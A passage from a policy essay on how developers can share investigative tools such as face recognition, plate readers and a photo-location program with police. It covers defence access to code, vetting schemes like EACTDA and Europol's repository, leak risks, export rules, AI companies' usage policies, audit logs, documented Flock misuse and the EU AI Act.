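An expert working under the defense's terms could probably have found a fault like FST's. The main weakness of those terms is that other defendants, and laboratories using the same program, might never hear about it. A later case shows how this can happen. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court let defense experts review TrueAllele's code under a protective order. One of them then testified for Anderson but did not connect the average error rate to any specific flaw in TrueAllele. Bove counted this against Anderson and noted that he had not asked permission to use findings from the earlier review.

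The expert may have stayed silent because he found nothing important, or because the order prevented him from mentioning what he found. He also received less access to the code than he wanted. If Cybergenetics had published the code, he could have shown the Third Circuit any faulty line, and Perlin could have answered him in public.

Access also achieves little if nobody reviews the code. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025), a murder case, computer scientists for the defense said that STRmix needed a comprehensive review, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted the program's results. Many defendants can't pay for a review that takes months. Publishing the code wouldn't change that, but it would let a university or a public defender's office do one review that everyone could use.

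A developer with good reasons to keep its code closed could come closer to that result by paying for an independent review of each major version and publishing the findings. It could also offer every defense expert the same terms, including permission to report faults to other courts and to laboratories that use the program. If the tool is hosted, the developer needs to save each version that police use in a case, along with its settings. Otherwise, by the time a suspect's lawyer asks to test the version that identified him, an update may have replaced it.

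## Limiting access to vetted agencies

A developer that doesn't want to publish a tool can still give it to police. The developer then has to decide which agencies qualify, how to check the people who apply, what to give them, and how to end their access if they misuse the tool.

### Checking who is asking and why

Most schemes first restrict access by type of organization. In 2013 NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, listed a program for collecting evidence from network routers as free only to public criminal justice agencies.

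The developer then has to check the individual. University College Dublin runs FREETOOL, a set of ten free programs for digital investigations. Officers can register themselves with a work email address if the project has already approved their agency's email domain. The project has 3,000 users from more than 100 agencies. This check takes little effort and keeps out most outsiders, but it confirms only that someone can use an agency email account. It would not stop a detective who wants to find his former wife, or someone who has broken into a detective's account. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send fake emergency requests for customer data.

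The European Commission's *Tool Request Guidelines* describe a stricter procedure for tools on its counterterrorism website. Applicants can't use a Gmail or Outlook address, and logging in requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. They must name their employer, explain in writing why they want the tool, and accept its terms. The Commission can later hold applicants to the reason they gave. But supporting documents are optional, and the form doesn't require a supervisor's approval.

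The developer of a tool as intrusive as Raven should require stronger verification. It could call the agency on a number it found independently, have a supervisor confirm the request, and repeat the check every year to end access for people who have changed jobs.

Vendors looking for customers have a reason to skip such checks. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, used to give individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. Free access can also avoid the public review a purchase normally receives. Crow's Nest's *At least eight Arizona law enforcement…* (2026) summarizes an investigation that found eight Arizona agencies had run more than 110,000 searches on Flock's plate-reader network without paid contracts. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before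 new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before the bureau published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases.

### How EACTDA finishes and shares research tools

The European Anti-Cybercrime Technology Development Association (EACTDA) is a non-profit founded in 2020. Through the EU-funded project Tools4LEAs (LEA stands for law enforcement agency), it finishes software from research projects and gives it to public security bodies with the source code and no license fee. EACTDA (2022) said in a conference presentation that most research projects end with a prototype that still lacks thorough testing, training material and support.

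A company or university that owns a prototype first signs a preliminary agreement to share it on EACTDA's terms, and EACTDA adds the prototype to a catalogue. A board of police users, chaired by the EU police agency Europol, ranks investigators' needs and can veto projects. EACTDA then asks the owners of prototypes that meet the most important needs to propose the remaining work. EACTDA pays up to 90% of their staff costs and all other costs.

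The owner licenses its existing software to EACTDA. EACTDA owns whatever the project adds and licenses those additions back to the owner. EACTDA then licenses the finished tool to public bodies, on condition that they license back any changes they make. If Dutch police fixed a fault, for example, EACTDA could pass the fix on to police in Finland.

Police in the EU get finished tools from the European Anti-Cybercrime Technology Development Association (EACTDA) through Europol, while other public bodies use EACTDA's repository, according to the Polish Platform for Homeland Security. The scheme covers the EU and the Schengen area, and Deutscher Präventionstag's *European Anti-Cybercrime Technology Development Association* lists forensic institutes among the intended users.

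These rules restrict only the free copies. Under the 2022 terms, the owner could also sell the finished tool to any other customer, and EACTDA set no limits on those sales. That makes sense for a program that speeds up reading log files, but if a tool could help a stalker, vetting the police would achieve little unless EACTDA also restricted the owner's sales. The terms may have changed, because EACTDA later reviewed its licensing at workshops with Europol, the French interior ministry and Dutch police, according to the Law and Internet Foundation.

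The Polish Platform for Homeland Security's *Beyond ARICA* (2025) reports that EACTDA's review takes about a year on average. ARICA, a tool that grades child abuse images by severity and searches them for clues to a victim's location, was ready to enter the review when its research funding ended in December 2024. Investigators have to work without the finished tool during the review, though an unreliable tool could also slow them down.

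Agencies also need help after they download a tool. EAFIP, an EU service that advises on public purchasing, lists a plan by EACTDA to buy installation, maintenance and support, with a contract notice expected in the second quarter of 2026.

### The Europol Tool Repository and STARLIGHT

The Europol Tool Repository is a catalogue of free software for police in the EU. An officer requests access, searches for a tool, downloads it and runs it locally. Officers can also submit their own tools, a process that CEPOL (2023), the EU's police training agency, covered in a webinar.

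According to Europol (2023), the repository held 24 tools in September 2023 and had more than 1,500 users, who had downloaded tools more than 1,000 times. Many users had therefore probably downloaded nothing. Europol also reported that national police used software from the repository to find a house where traffickers had held people, then arrested several suspects and freed several other victims. Europol named neither the country nor the tool, so outsiders can't judge whether the police would have found the house without it.

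By mid-2025 the repository had grown to 42 tools, but police forces had made only 12 requests for help using them in operations, according to Europol (2025). The targets for 2026 were 45 tools and 20 requests.

Those targets are small compared with the output of STARLIGHT, a research project that, according to Vicomtech's *Sustainable Autonomy and Resilience for LEAs using AI against High priority Threats*, ran from October 2021 to January 2026. CORDIS's *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data* reports that STARLIGHT developed or improved more than 70 AI tools for police. One collects and classifies illegal material from the dark web, and others clean up audio recordings or use location data to forecast suspicious movements. Police officers and technical teams developed the tools together in six-month cycles, and the project built its own repository for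 sharing tools and data sets.

There seems to be no public count of how many STARLIGHT tools police now use. Even if STARLIGHT tools filled all 45 places in Europol's 2026 target, at least 25 others would have to reach police some other way. Cédric Gouy-Pailler, a member of the project's technical committee, called the connection between police and agencies like Europol the project's true legacy. That connection will help only if someone keeps paying to maintain the tools. A developer that gives a tool to a closed group should therefore agree at the start on who will pay to maintain it, because outside volunteers can't take over code they aren't allowed to see.

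### What source code adds, and who is left out

An agency that has a tool's source code can inspect and adapt the tool, keep its searches private, and go on using it if the developer closes. Europol goes further by running a separate code repository where police forces write software together. An agency with hosted access can do these things only if the host agrees, but hosted access is safer for a tool that finds private people because the host keeps control.

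Sharing code within a closed group doesn't help a defendant. Only public security bodies qualify for Tools4LEAs, so a defense expert doesn't, even if the evidence in the case came from one of its tools. Fear of a leak is a weak reason for this exclusion, because if officers in dozens of agencies can read the code, one more reader under a court order adds very little risk. A developer could write access for defense experts into its license from the start, so that a defendant doesn't have to fight for it.

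Journalists usually have even less access. For Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, reporters asked Europol for documents about its AI program. The agency refused to release data protection assessments or model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. It argued that these details could help criminals, but the European Ombudsman repeatedly questioned the vagueness of its reasons.

A regulator with access to the same program did change how Europol used a tool. When Europol planned to use face recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, the EU's data protection supervisor warned that it might be less accurate on children, and Europol then excluded children under 12. Oversight of other rights was weaker. Europol's own fundamental rights officer wrote in several reports that no tools existed for assessing how AI affects those rights.

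Some of this information could be public even when the software isn't. In Britain, a police program against organized exploitation gives forces a security risk report and a data protection assessment with each tool, according to TOEX's *Technical Support*. Publishing those documents without the sensitive details would let outsiders see what a tool does and how it might fail.

Police in poorer countries are left out too. A child-protection unit in Kenya can't join Tools4LEAs, although it may have less money for commercial software than any agency that can join. FREETOOL reaches dozens of jurisdictions, which shows that a vetted scheme can cover more countries if someone will check more agencies.

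### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview shows how much a vendor can narrow its customer base after starting with few restrictions. Its software searches a database of faces collected from the web, which by 2022 held more than 10 billion faceprints, the numerical descriptions used for matching. Business Insider cites earlier reporting that Clearview had given the software to more than 200 private entities. Employees of companies including Walmart and Bank of America ran thousands of searches. The billionaire head of a grocery chain reportedly used it to look into his daughter's dates.

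The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups sued Clearview in 2020, and the company settled in 2022 without admitting fault. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to the database, paid or free, apart from narrow exceptions in Illinois law. The ban is permanent and nationwide, though it would end if a new law allowed such access. It also covers government employees who are not acting in an official capacity. For five years, Clearview also may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois.

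Elsewhere in the United States, the settlement doesn't restrict government customers. It doesn't require them to have a warrant, to be investigating a serious crime or even to have an open case. Clearview may also sell its matching algorithm to private customers without the face photos, according to Input's *We'll take it*. Withholding the photos is probably effective, because a customer with only the algorithm would have to collect billions of them to build an equivalent service.

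PimEyes, by contrast, lets anyone upload a face and search for it on the open web. Writing in The New York Times in 2022, Hill found it alarmingly accurate and reported that a subscription cost about $30 a month. The company told users to search only for themselves but had no reliable way to enforce this. In 2023 it said it had begun to block searches for children's faces and had banned more than 200 accounts over such searches. So even an open service can restrict some uses if it runs on the company's own servers.

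| | Clearview AI | PimEyes |
|---|---|---|
| Who may search | Mainly government agencies | Anyone; subscribers see where each photo appears |
| Where the photos come from | Social media and other websites | Websites, but not the main social networks |
| Main check on the user | Employment by a customer agency | A promise to search only for oneself |
| Removal from results | The settlement guarantees an opt-out for Illinois residents | An opt-out form for anyone |

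Closing Clearview to the public protects people less than it otherwise would, because the public can use PimEyes. The restriction still protects people whom only Clearview can find, who might include a woman who appears only in friends' posts on a social network. But restricting who can search doesn't remove the harm that both services do to people by collecting their photos without asking. Clearview is still contesting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business.

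Restrictions can also loosen after the first approval. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates. An agency approved to match faces shouldn't receive that function automatically, because it exposes people who were never in the photo. Customers may also want to share a tool with other agencies. US immigration officials want to give their face recognition tool to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). A developer that vets only the first agency needs a contract that prohibits such sharing, or it will lose control over who uses the tool.

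### Whether restrictions hold

Several police-only tools have reached outsiders. Microsoft distributed COFEE, a program for collecting evidence from a running computer, free to police through Interpol and a US training organization. In November 2009, copies appeared on file-sharing sites. Microsoft said it was not very concerned because the program mostly bundled common tools, but within weeks two programmers released software intended to block it. PhotoDNA also leaked after Microsoft had shared it with hundreds of organizations.

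Hardware can reach unvetted buyers through resale. Brewster reported in Forbes in 2019 that devices made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, which police use to extract data from phones, were on sale on eBay for as little as $100, compared with about $6,000 new. A security researcher who bought several found records of the phones that earlier owners had searched. The used devices probably couldn't open the newest phones, but they might still have let a jealous partner open an older one.

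Hosting a tool on the developer's own servers reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. In 2020 Clearview told customers that an intruder had obtained its client list, and TechCrunch reported that a badly configured server had exposed its source code. There was no public report that the database of faces had leaked. If the database stayed on Clearview's servers, outsiders couldn't run the service even with the code.

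The number of recipients matters a great deal when each one holds a copy. If every agency has the same independent chance p of leaking a tool in a year, the chance that at least one of n agencies does so is:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agency had a 1% chance of leaking the tool in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten agencies and 63% with 100. Over five years, the chance with 100 agencies would rise above 99%. Nobody knows the true rate, and agencies differ, but a developer that gives copies to 100 agencies should plan for the tool to become public. Putting a different hidden mark in each copy could help identify the source of a leak and discourage carelessness.

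Restriction may still have helped in these cases, since outsiders may have had to wait years for a copy and some leaked tools were out of date. Known leaks are an incomplete sample, because someone who quietly obtains a police tool has no reason to announce it. Restriction works best for hosted tools that depend on a large private database, and worst for small standalone programs.

### Selling to police abroad

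Export law limits some transfers to other countries. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods requires a license to export listed surveillance technology. Unlisted items specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunications systems also need a license if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a plan through its own checks has to notify the authorities. Under Commission guidance from 2024, some face recognition could qualify. A photo-location tool is a harder case, since its maker could argue that it wasn't designed for covert surveillance.

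The United States considers human rights when it reviews most export license applications. It also keeps a list of foreign organizations that generally can't receive US technology without a license. In 2019 it added to the list several Chinese surveillance companies and police bureaus in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs.

Both systems largely exempt software that anyone can freely download. A company may therefore need a license to sell a tool to a single foreign police force but not to release it publicly. US rules may also not apply when a foreign customer uses a hosted tool without receiving the software. When no license is required, the developer has to do the vetting.

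Vendors have often done a poor job of limiting access to vetted agencies. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware only to governments. In 2015 intruders published its source code and internal files, which showed sales to Sudan's security service. Italy withdrew the company's general export license the following year. By then its customers already had the software, and the leak had made it publicly available.

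Police may keep using a tool after its vendor stops selling to them. Cellebrite said in 2020 that it would stop selling to China and Hong Kong, but Hvistendahl reported in The Intercept in 2021 that Chinese police had kept buying its products through resellers. In December 2024 Amnesty International found that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's products to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, in some cases before installing spyware. Two months later the company cut off some of its Serbian customers. It acted because outsiders had examined the victims' phones, so a vendor can't assume its own checks would find such abuse.

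A developer should examine each agency as well as its country, even though limiting a tool to EU members would be more convenient. The justice minister of Poland, an EU member, said in 2024 that the country's services had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were opposition politicians. The developer should ask whether courts can review the agency's searches, whether the agency also investigates protesters or journalists, and whether other services can use its equipment.

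A unit that finds abused children may do good work inside a government that jails its critics. Sharing a tool's source code with the unit could also give the tool to the political police, but refusing all help could leave a child unidentified. The developer could instead accept individual images from the unit, confirm that each one relates to child abuse, run the search itself and return only the likely location. This takes much more staff time per case than handing over the tool, and the developer would need legal authority to handle the images. But the unit couldn't use the tool on a photo of a protester, and the developer could stop running searches at any time.

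## Setting and enforcing limits on police use

Staff at an agency that passes a developer's vetting may still misuse the tool. The developer can forbid certain uses in its terms, build checks into the software, and cut off officers who break the rules. EU law adds duties that apply regardless of the developer's terms.

### What four AI companies allow

Developers often build investigator tools on a general-purpose model that another company hosts. That company's rules then bind both the tool's developer and the police who use it.

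Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using its Claude models to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including whether to investigate or arrest someone. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026. It also bars them from using Claude to track people without consent, either live or from data collected earlier. Anthropic gives face recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations as examples. Customers also may not use Claude to improve other surveillance tools, which on a plain reading would stop Graylark from using Claude to work on Raven. Police may use Claude for legal research and analysis.

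Anthropic allows Claude to recommend decisions in areas such as medicine and credit if a qualified person reviews each recommendation and the person affected learns that AI was involved. It does not offer police this option, so Claude may not suggest an arrest even if a detective reviews the suggestion.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, require police to get the company's approval for any law enforcement purpose. OpenAI decides case by case, considering the customer, the proposed use and the safeguards, and an approval covers only that customer and use. The policies also list things customers may "never" do, such as build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, identify people in public by their faces in real time, or predict crime from someone's traits alone. OpenAI may waive "certain restrictions" for approved partners but doesn't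 list which ones. The word "never" suggests that these bans stay in place.

Google's rules are more general. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using biometrics without legally required consent. The exceptions described in Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* are for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses.

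The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services contains the most specific ban. No one may use the services for face recognition by or for a state or local police department in the United States, though the ban doesn't name federal agencies. The code also forbids police anywhere to run live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

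| Company | Main bans that affect police | What police may do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Suggesting whom to investigate or arrest; tracking without consent; face recognition | Legal research and analysis; work with aggregated or anonymized data | Contracts with some government customers, whom the policy does not name |
| OpenAI | Any police use without approval; live face recognition in public | Whatever OpenAI approves for that agency | Case by case, with no list of approvals in the policy |
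| Google | Tracking or monitoring without consent | Uses outside the general bans | Certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses |
| Microsoft | Face recognition for US state and local police; live face recognition on officers' cameras | Some inferences about people, if lawful and subject to independent courts | Several written into the public code; approved customers get others |

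These differences matter even when a detective wants to find out where someone photographed a trafficked girl. OpenAI would require the detective's department to ask first. Microsoft bans unlawful or persistent tracking, which probably doesn't include a lawful search on one photo. Whether Anthropic and Google allow the search depends on whether finding one location counts as tracking, and their rules don't make that clear.

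### The dispute over Anthropic's rules

Anthropic used to have explicit rules for police use. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned every official law enforcement application, with two exceptions. Police could use Claude for office work, such as training, accounting and summarizing documents. They could also use it to analyze data to locate missing persons, including in trafficking cases, if this did not impair anyone's civil liberties or human rights.

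The company reworded the section in August 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell what was permitted, and that the new wording didn't change what was allowed. But the current policy doesn't mention missing persons. If the old permission still stands, a careful police unit might wrongly conclude that it can't use Claude to look for a trafficked child. Anthropic could fix this by restoring the exception to the public text.

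Two days after the new wording took effect, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The company's rules limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude.

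Two senior Trump administration officials, speaking anonymously, worried that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively for political reasons and kept them vague so it could interpret them broadly. Anthropic declined to comment. The complaint about vagueness was partly fair. According to Albergotti, Anthropic had not defined domestic surveillance in a police context, while OpenAI at the time banned only "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that lawful monitoring was acceptable. The evidence for selective enforcement is much weaker, because Albergotti gives no example of a similar request that Anthropic granted.

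Albergotti also objected more broadly that an agency that buys Microsoft Office doesn't have to tell Microsoft what it tracks in Excel, and he questioned why an AI company should have a say. One answer is that a spreadsheet program can't search for a person by itself. But the officials also had a practical concern. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work, and a restriction is harder on an agency that has no good alternative.

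The current wording is more specific. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* describes most of the changes as clarifications, some of them based on surveillance misuse the company had seen in the past year. Anthropic can still write separate terms for selected government customers, as its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced in 2024. To judge whether the company treats similar agencies alike, outsiders would need to know which agencies received such terms and for what purposes.

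Enforcement has also become stricter. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and can now act when it suspects one. Anthropic also added warnings and partial limits to its possible responses. A company that sells police a tool built on Claude should have a second model ready, because a mistaken suspicion could interrupt an investigation.

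In a separate dispute over military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

OpenAI leaves more to its own judgment. In its principles for national security partnerships, it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it describes as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so it might accept a large program that a legislature had approved. OpenAI expects its decisions to accumulate like case law, but promises to share that record only within the company. Publishing the type of agency and the purpose for each approval would let outsiders check for consistency without revealing any investigation.

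Amazon set a clearer limit earlier, in June 2020, when it stopped police from using its face recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Organizations such as Thorn could keep using Rekognition to find trafficked and missing children. Police who wanted face recognition could still buy it from Clearview.

### Controls inside a tool

A usage policy is unlikely to deter an officer who is willing to break the law. The developer can make misuse harder by adding controls to the software.

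A common control is a required case number. If the field accepts any text, an officer can type nonsense, as the officer in Norfolk did. The control is much stronger if the tool checks the number against the department's records and blocks the search unless the case is open and the officer is assigned to it. An officer could still attach a private search to a real case, so the tool should also require the officer to explain how the plate, face or photo relates to that case. This gives a reviewer something to check.

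A search log should record who searched, when, for what, for which case, and what the tool returned. It also has to be hard to alter. One way is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash. Unlike a perceptual hash, it changes completely if even one character of the input changes. Editing an old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the tool sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body each night, the department can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. But the fingerprints don't reveal a search that the tool never logged.

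Requiring a supervisor to approve every plate search would probably slow police down too much, but it makes sense for searches that could reveal where someone lives. In an emergency, the officer could search at once and have a supervisor review the search the next day. Approval fails when the supervisor misuses the tool, so someone outside the department needs to review a chief's searches.

Outside audits catch some of what gets through. Suppose an auditor reviews a random share f of all searches and recognizes an improper one with probability d. For an officer who makes k improper searches, the chance that the auditor catches at least one is:

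P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f × d)ᵏ

If an auditor reviews 1% of searches and recognizes half of the improper ones, an officer who makes 600 improper searches has about a 95% chance of being caught. The chance falls to about 5% for an officer who makes ten, which may be enough to find out where a woman now lives. The auditor could do better by having software flag suspicious patterns, such as one officer repeatedly searching for the same plate without a matching case. Some flagged searches will be legitimate, but a reviewer can quickly ask about them.

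Finally, someone must be able to suspend the officer's access to the tool, or the whole agency's. A host can do this easily. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, though presumably very few belonged to police. But a developer that depends on a few police customers has a financial reason to hesitate, so its contract should specify what will lead to a suspension.

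### How the controls performed at Flock

Flock's plate-reader network had some of these controls while officers were misusing it. Officers had to enter a reason for each search, and the system kept a log. The Washington Post's count of at least 46 officers charged or accused over Flock searches is therefore evidence about how well such controls work. The table lists three cases of officers tracking people they knew and two disputes over what police should use the network for.

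| Case | Searches | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chief in Georgia | About 600, for a former girlfriend and her daughter | The woman learned the extent from a website that collects search logs | Criminal charges |
| Police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas | 228, for a former girlfriend and her new partner | The state body that licenses police investigated and released its findings | He resigned and lost his license |
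| Officer in Milwaukee | 179, for a person he was dating and that person's former partner | One of them found the searches on a website of collected logs | A criminal charge |
| Sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas | One, across more than 83,000 cameras, for a woman who had had an abortion | 404 Media obtained the logs | Flock began filtering such searches in some states |
| Local police searching on immigration matters | More than 4,000 | 404 Media obtained logs from a police department in Illinois | Flock paused pilot projects with federal agencies |

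Having to enter a reason did not prevent any of these searches, and the chief in Sedgwick entered false reasons. Checking a case number against department records would have made the three personal searches harder, but the two chiefs could probably have got around this check or told a subordinate to. Supervisor approval might have stopped the Milwaukee officer, unless his supervisor approved requests without reading them.

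The Texas search was exposed because the officer recorded that the woman had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained records showing that deputies had opened an investigation into the fetus's death. An officer who expects criticism can write just "investigation" instead. Flock has since introduced a list of offenses for officers to choose from, which makes searches easier to count. But a list without room for an explanation would have hidden what made the Texas search controversial.

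In four of the five cases, people outside the police learned what had happened from the logs. These cases probably understate how often departments catch their own officers, because a department that finds misuse may discipline the officer quietly. But other evidence suggests that many departments don't look for misuse. California's state auditor examined four agencies' plate-reader programs in 2020 and found that none had audited officers' searches, although state law had required safeguards against misuse since 2016. When Minnesota's legislative auditor examined searches of driver's license records in 2013, over half of the police users had made searches that looked questionable. Some of those searches may have had a good reason, but the systematic review still found far more to investigate than individual complaints would have.

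Outsiders can also find patterns that no single department would notice. In 2025 the EFF analyzed about 12 million Flock searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that over 50 agencies had run searches connected to protests. Some of those searches may have concerned real crimes at a protest. The logs aren't enough to establish whether they did, but a city council can use them to decide which searches to ask about.

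If the logs are published, a drug dealer could also check whether police are looking for his car. One solution is to publish the officer's agency, the date and the type of offense promptly, but let people look up their own plates only after a delay, and only once the case is closed. A stalked woman would be unprotected during the delay, so an independent auditor would still need to see the full logs immediately.

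Police staff were misusing databases long before Flock existed. The Associated Press counted more than 325 occasions between 2013 and 2015 when police staff across the United States resigned, were fired or were suspended for it. Plate readers and photo-location tools increase the temptation because they can show an officer where someone is now or where she lives, while an older database might hold only an outdated address.

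### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans some police uses. No one may build a face recognition database by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own. Police may not use a profile or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. They may use real-time face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a trafficking victim, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. National law must also allow it, and police normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. These bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

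The Act classes other police systems as high-risk and permits them under conditions. These include systems that match faces after the event, assess the reliability of evidence, or profile people during an investigation. Raven is harder to classify because locating a photo isn't on the list. It would be more likely to count as high-risk if police combined its results with other records to profile someone.

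Providers of high-risk systems must test them, document how they work, manage their risks and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. The systems must log events automatically, and the logs must generally be kept for at least six months. For face recognition, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the image that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

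Police who want to search for a suspect's face in recorded footage need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need approval for a first attempt to identify a suspect if it is based on facts directly linked to the crime. This is the usual reason for running a face search, so the rule will apply less often than it first appears.

The EU AI Act generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not those that someone places on the market or puts into service as high-risk systems, or those used for banned purposes. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest however the software is licensed. An organization that gives police a finished face-matching program, even for free, is more likely to have a provider's duties under the Act than a researcher who posts experimental code. A police force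 that adapts a general open model to assess suspects may also take on those duties.

The Act also creates a public register of high-risk systems, but police systems go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see, so residents can't use it to find out which tools their local police have. Even in the closed section, providers don't have to describe the data a police system uses or how it reaches its results, and police don't have to summarize their assessment of how it affects people's rights. There is a case for hiding a detector's weaknesses from offenders, but the public could still be told that a police force uses face recognition.

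The duties for high-risk police systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. For now, the bans apply but the requirements on logs and registration do not, so a developer that wants those protections has to put them in its contracts.

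### What agencies are advised to disclose

Two recent guides recommend more openness than the register will provide. *Decoding Transparency* (2026), from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, draws on interviews with 52 people on five continents, mainly specialists in fields such as policing, human rights and public communication. It advises police to tell the public which AI systems they use, for what purposes and under what rules, and to explain what they have to keep secret and why. It also recommends giving specialists more detail, including accuracy figures, data sources and safeguards.

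UNICRI also advises agencies to put transparency clauses in their contracts with vendors. These clauses help because vendors often keep accuracy figures confidential, which prevents agencies from publishing them. A developer could offer such a clause without being asked.

In an earlier survey by UNICRI and Interpol, people who trusted the authorities more were also more accepting of police AI. This correlation doesn't prove that disclosure would increase trust, and disclosing a badly run program might well reduce it, with good reason. The better argument for disclosure is that courts, journalists and city councils can't correct misuse they don't know about.

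Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) gives police a seven-step method for deciding whether to use a new technology. Police describe the moral problem, collect the facts, list the people affected, choose the values that matter most, work out options, assess them and write a short summary. To assess the options, they first ask four questions about each one. Would it always be appropriate in similar conditions? Does it serve the interests of the people concerned, without treating them only as a means? Would the public accept it if they knew? Does the agency have the skills and resources to take responsibility for it? If any answer is no, police should change the plan or drop it. They then compare the likely consequences of the remaining options.

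A department's plan to run Raven on every interior photo found on seized phones would probably fail the third test, because most of those photos would show the homes of people suspected of nothing. Using Raven only on photos linked to a trafficking investigation would be much more likely to pass. The method's weakness is that police apply it to themselves and may misjudge what the public would accept. A department could reduce that risk by publishing its answers and asking the public whether it agrees with them.

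Europol acknowledges that openness can make a lawful surveillance method useless by prompting countermeasures. It still treats disclosure as the default, so an agency has to justify keeping something secret. It suggests telling the public when and where police use a technology without giving every technical detail, or letting an oversight committee see the details withheld from the public.

A police department using Raven could publish the offenses for which officers may use it, who audits the logs, and the number of searches each year, including how many led to a confirmed address and how many to a wrong one. It could withhold the kinds of rooms the tool fails to recognize, since traffickers could use that information to choose where to take photos.

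### Which controls survive the handover of code

Most of the technical controls depend on who runs the software. If an agency has the source code, a programmer there can delete the line that requires a case number. The table compares a hosted tool with one that runs on the agency's machines.

| Control | Hosted by the developer | Run by the agency from source code |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use in the contract | The developer can compare them with actual searches | Remain binding, but the developer relies on reports from the agency or outsiders |
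| Required case number | Officers can't remove it | Works until someone at the agency removes it |
| Search log | The developer can keep its own copy | The agency can switch it off; an outside copy protects only what the tool has already logged |
| Supervisor approval | The software can enforce it | Survives as a department rule |
| Outside audit | The auditor can get records without the agency's help | Survives if a contract or law gives the auditor access |
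| Limit on the number of searches | Enforced for each account | Easily removed |
| Suspension | Immediate | The developer can stop updates and support, but the tool still works |
| Legal duties | Apply | Apply |

A developer can keep some control after sharing code if the tool needs reference data that stays on the developer's servers. The agency could inspect and adapt the code, but the developer would log each search of the data and require a valid case number for it. This would suit a tool like Raven.

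Hosting a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone monitors its use, as the misuse at Flock showed. Agencies may also require a hosted model to run in a secure environment where the developer sees little. OpenAI accepts that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings. It wants government oversight officials with the authority and expertise to review such uses, helped where necessary by audit logs and software that detects misuse. Before agreeing to a sale, a developer that can't see the searches itself should find out who those officials are and how often they read the logs.

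If a developer publishes a tool for everyone, police departments that download it are still subject to the law, their own rules and any outside auditor with access to their computers, while a stalker who downloads it has no supervisor or auditor.

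## Comparing the options with numbers

Publishing an investigator tool makes it available to police units that no vetting scheme would reach, but also to any stalker or trafficker who wants it. To choose between publishing and restricting the tool, the developer has to estimate how large each effect would be.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have obtained it anyway. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to have produced it. The zone depends on what the developer publishes. A paper's ideas mostly help experts, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

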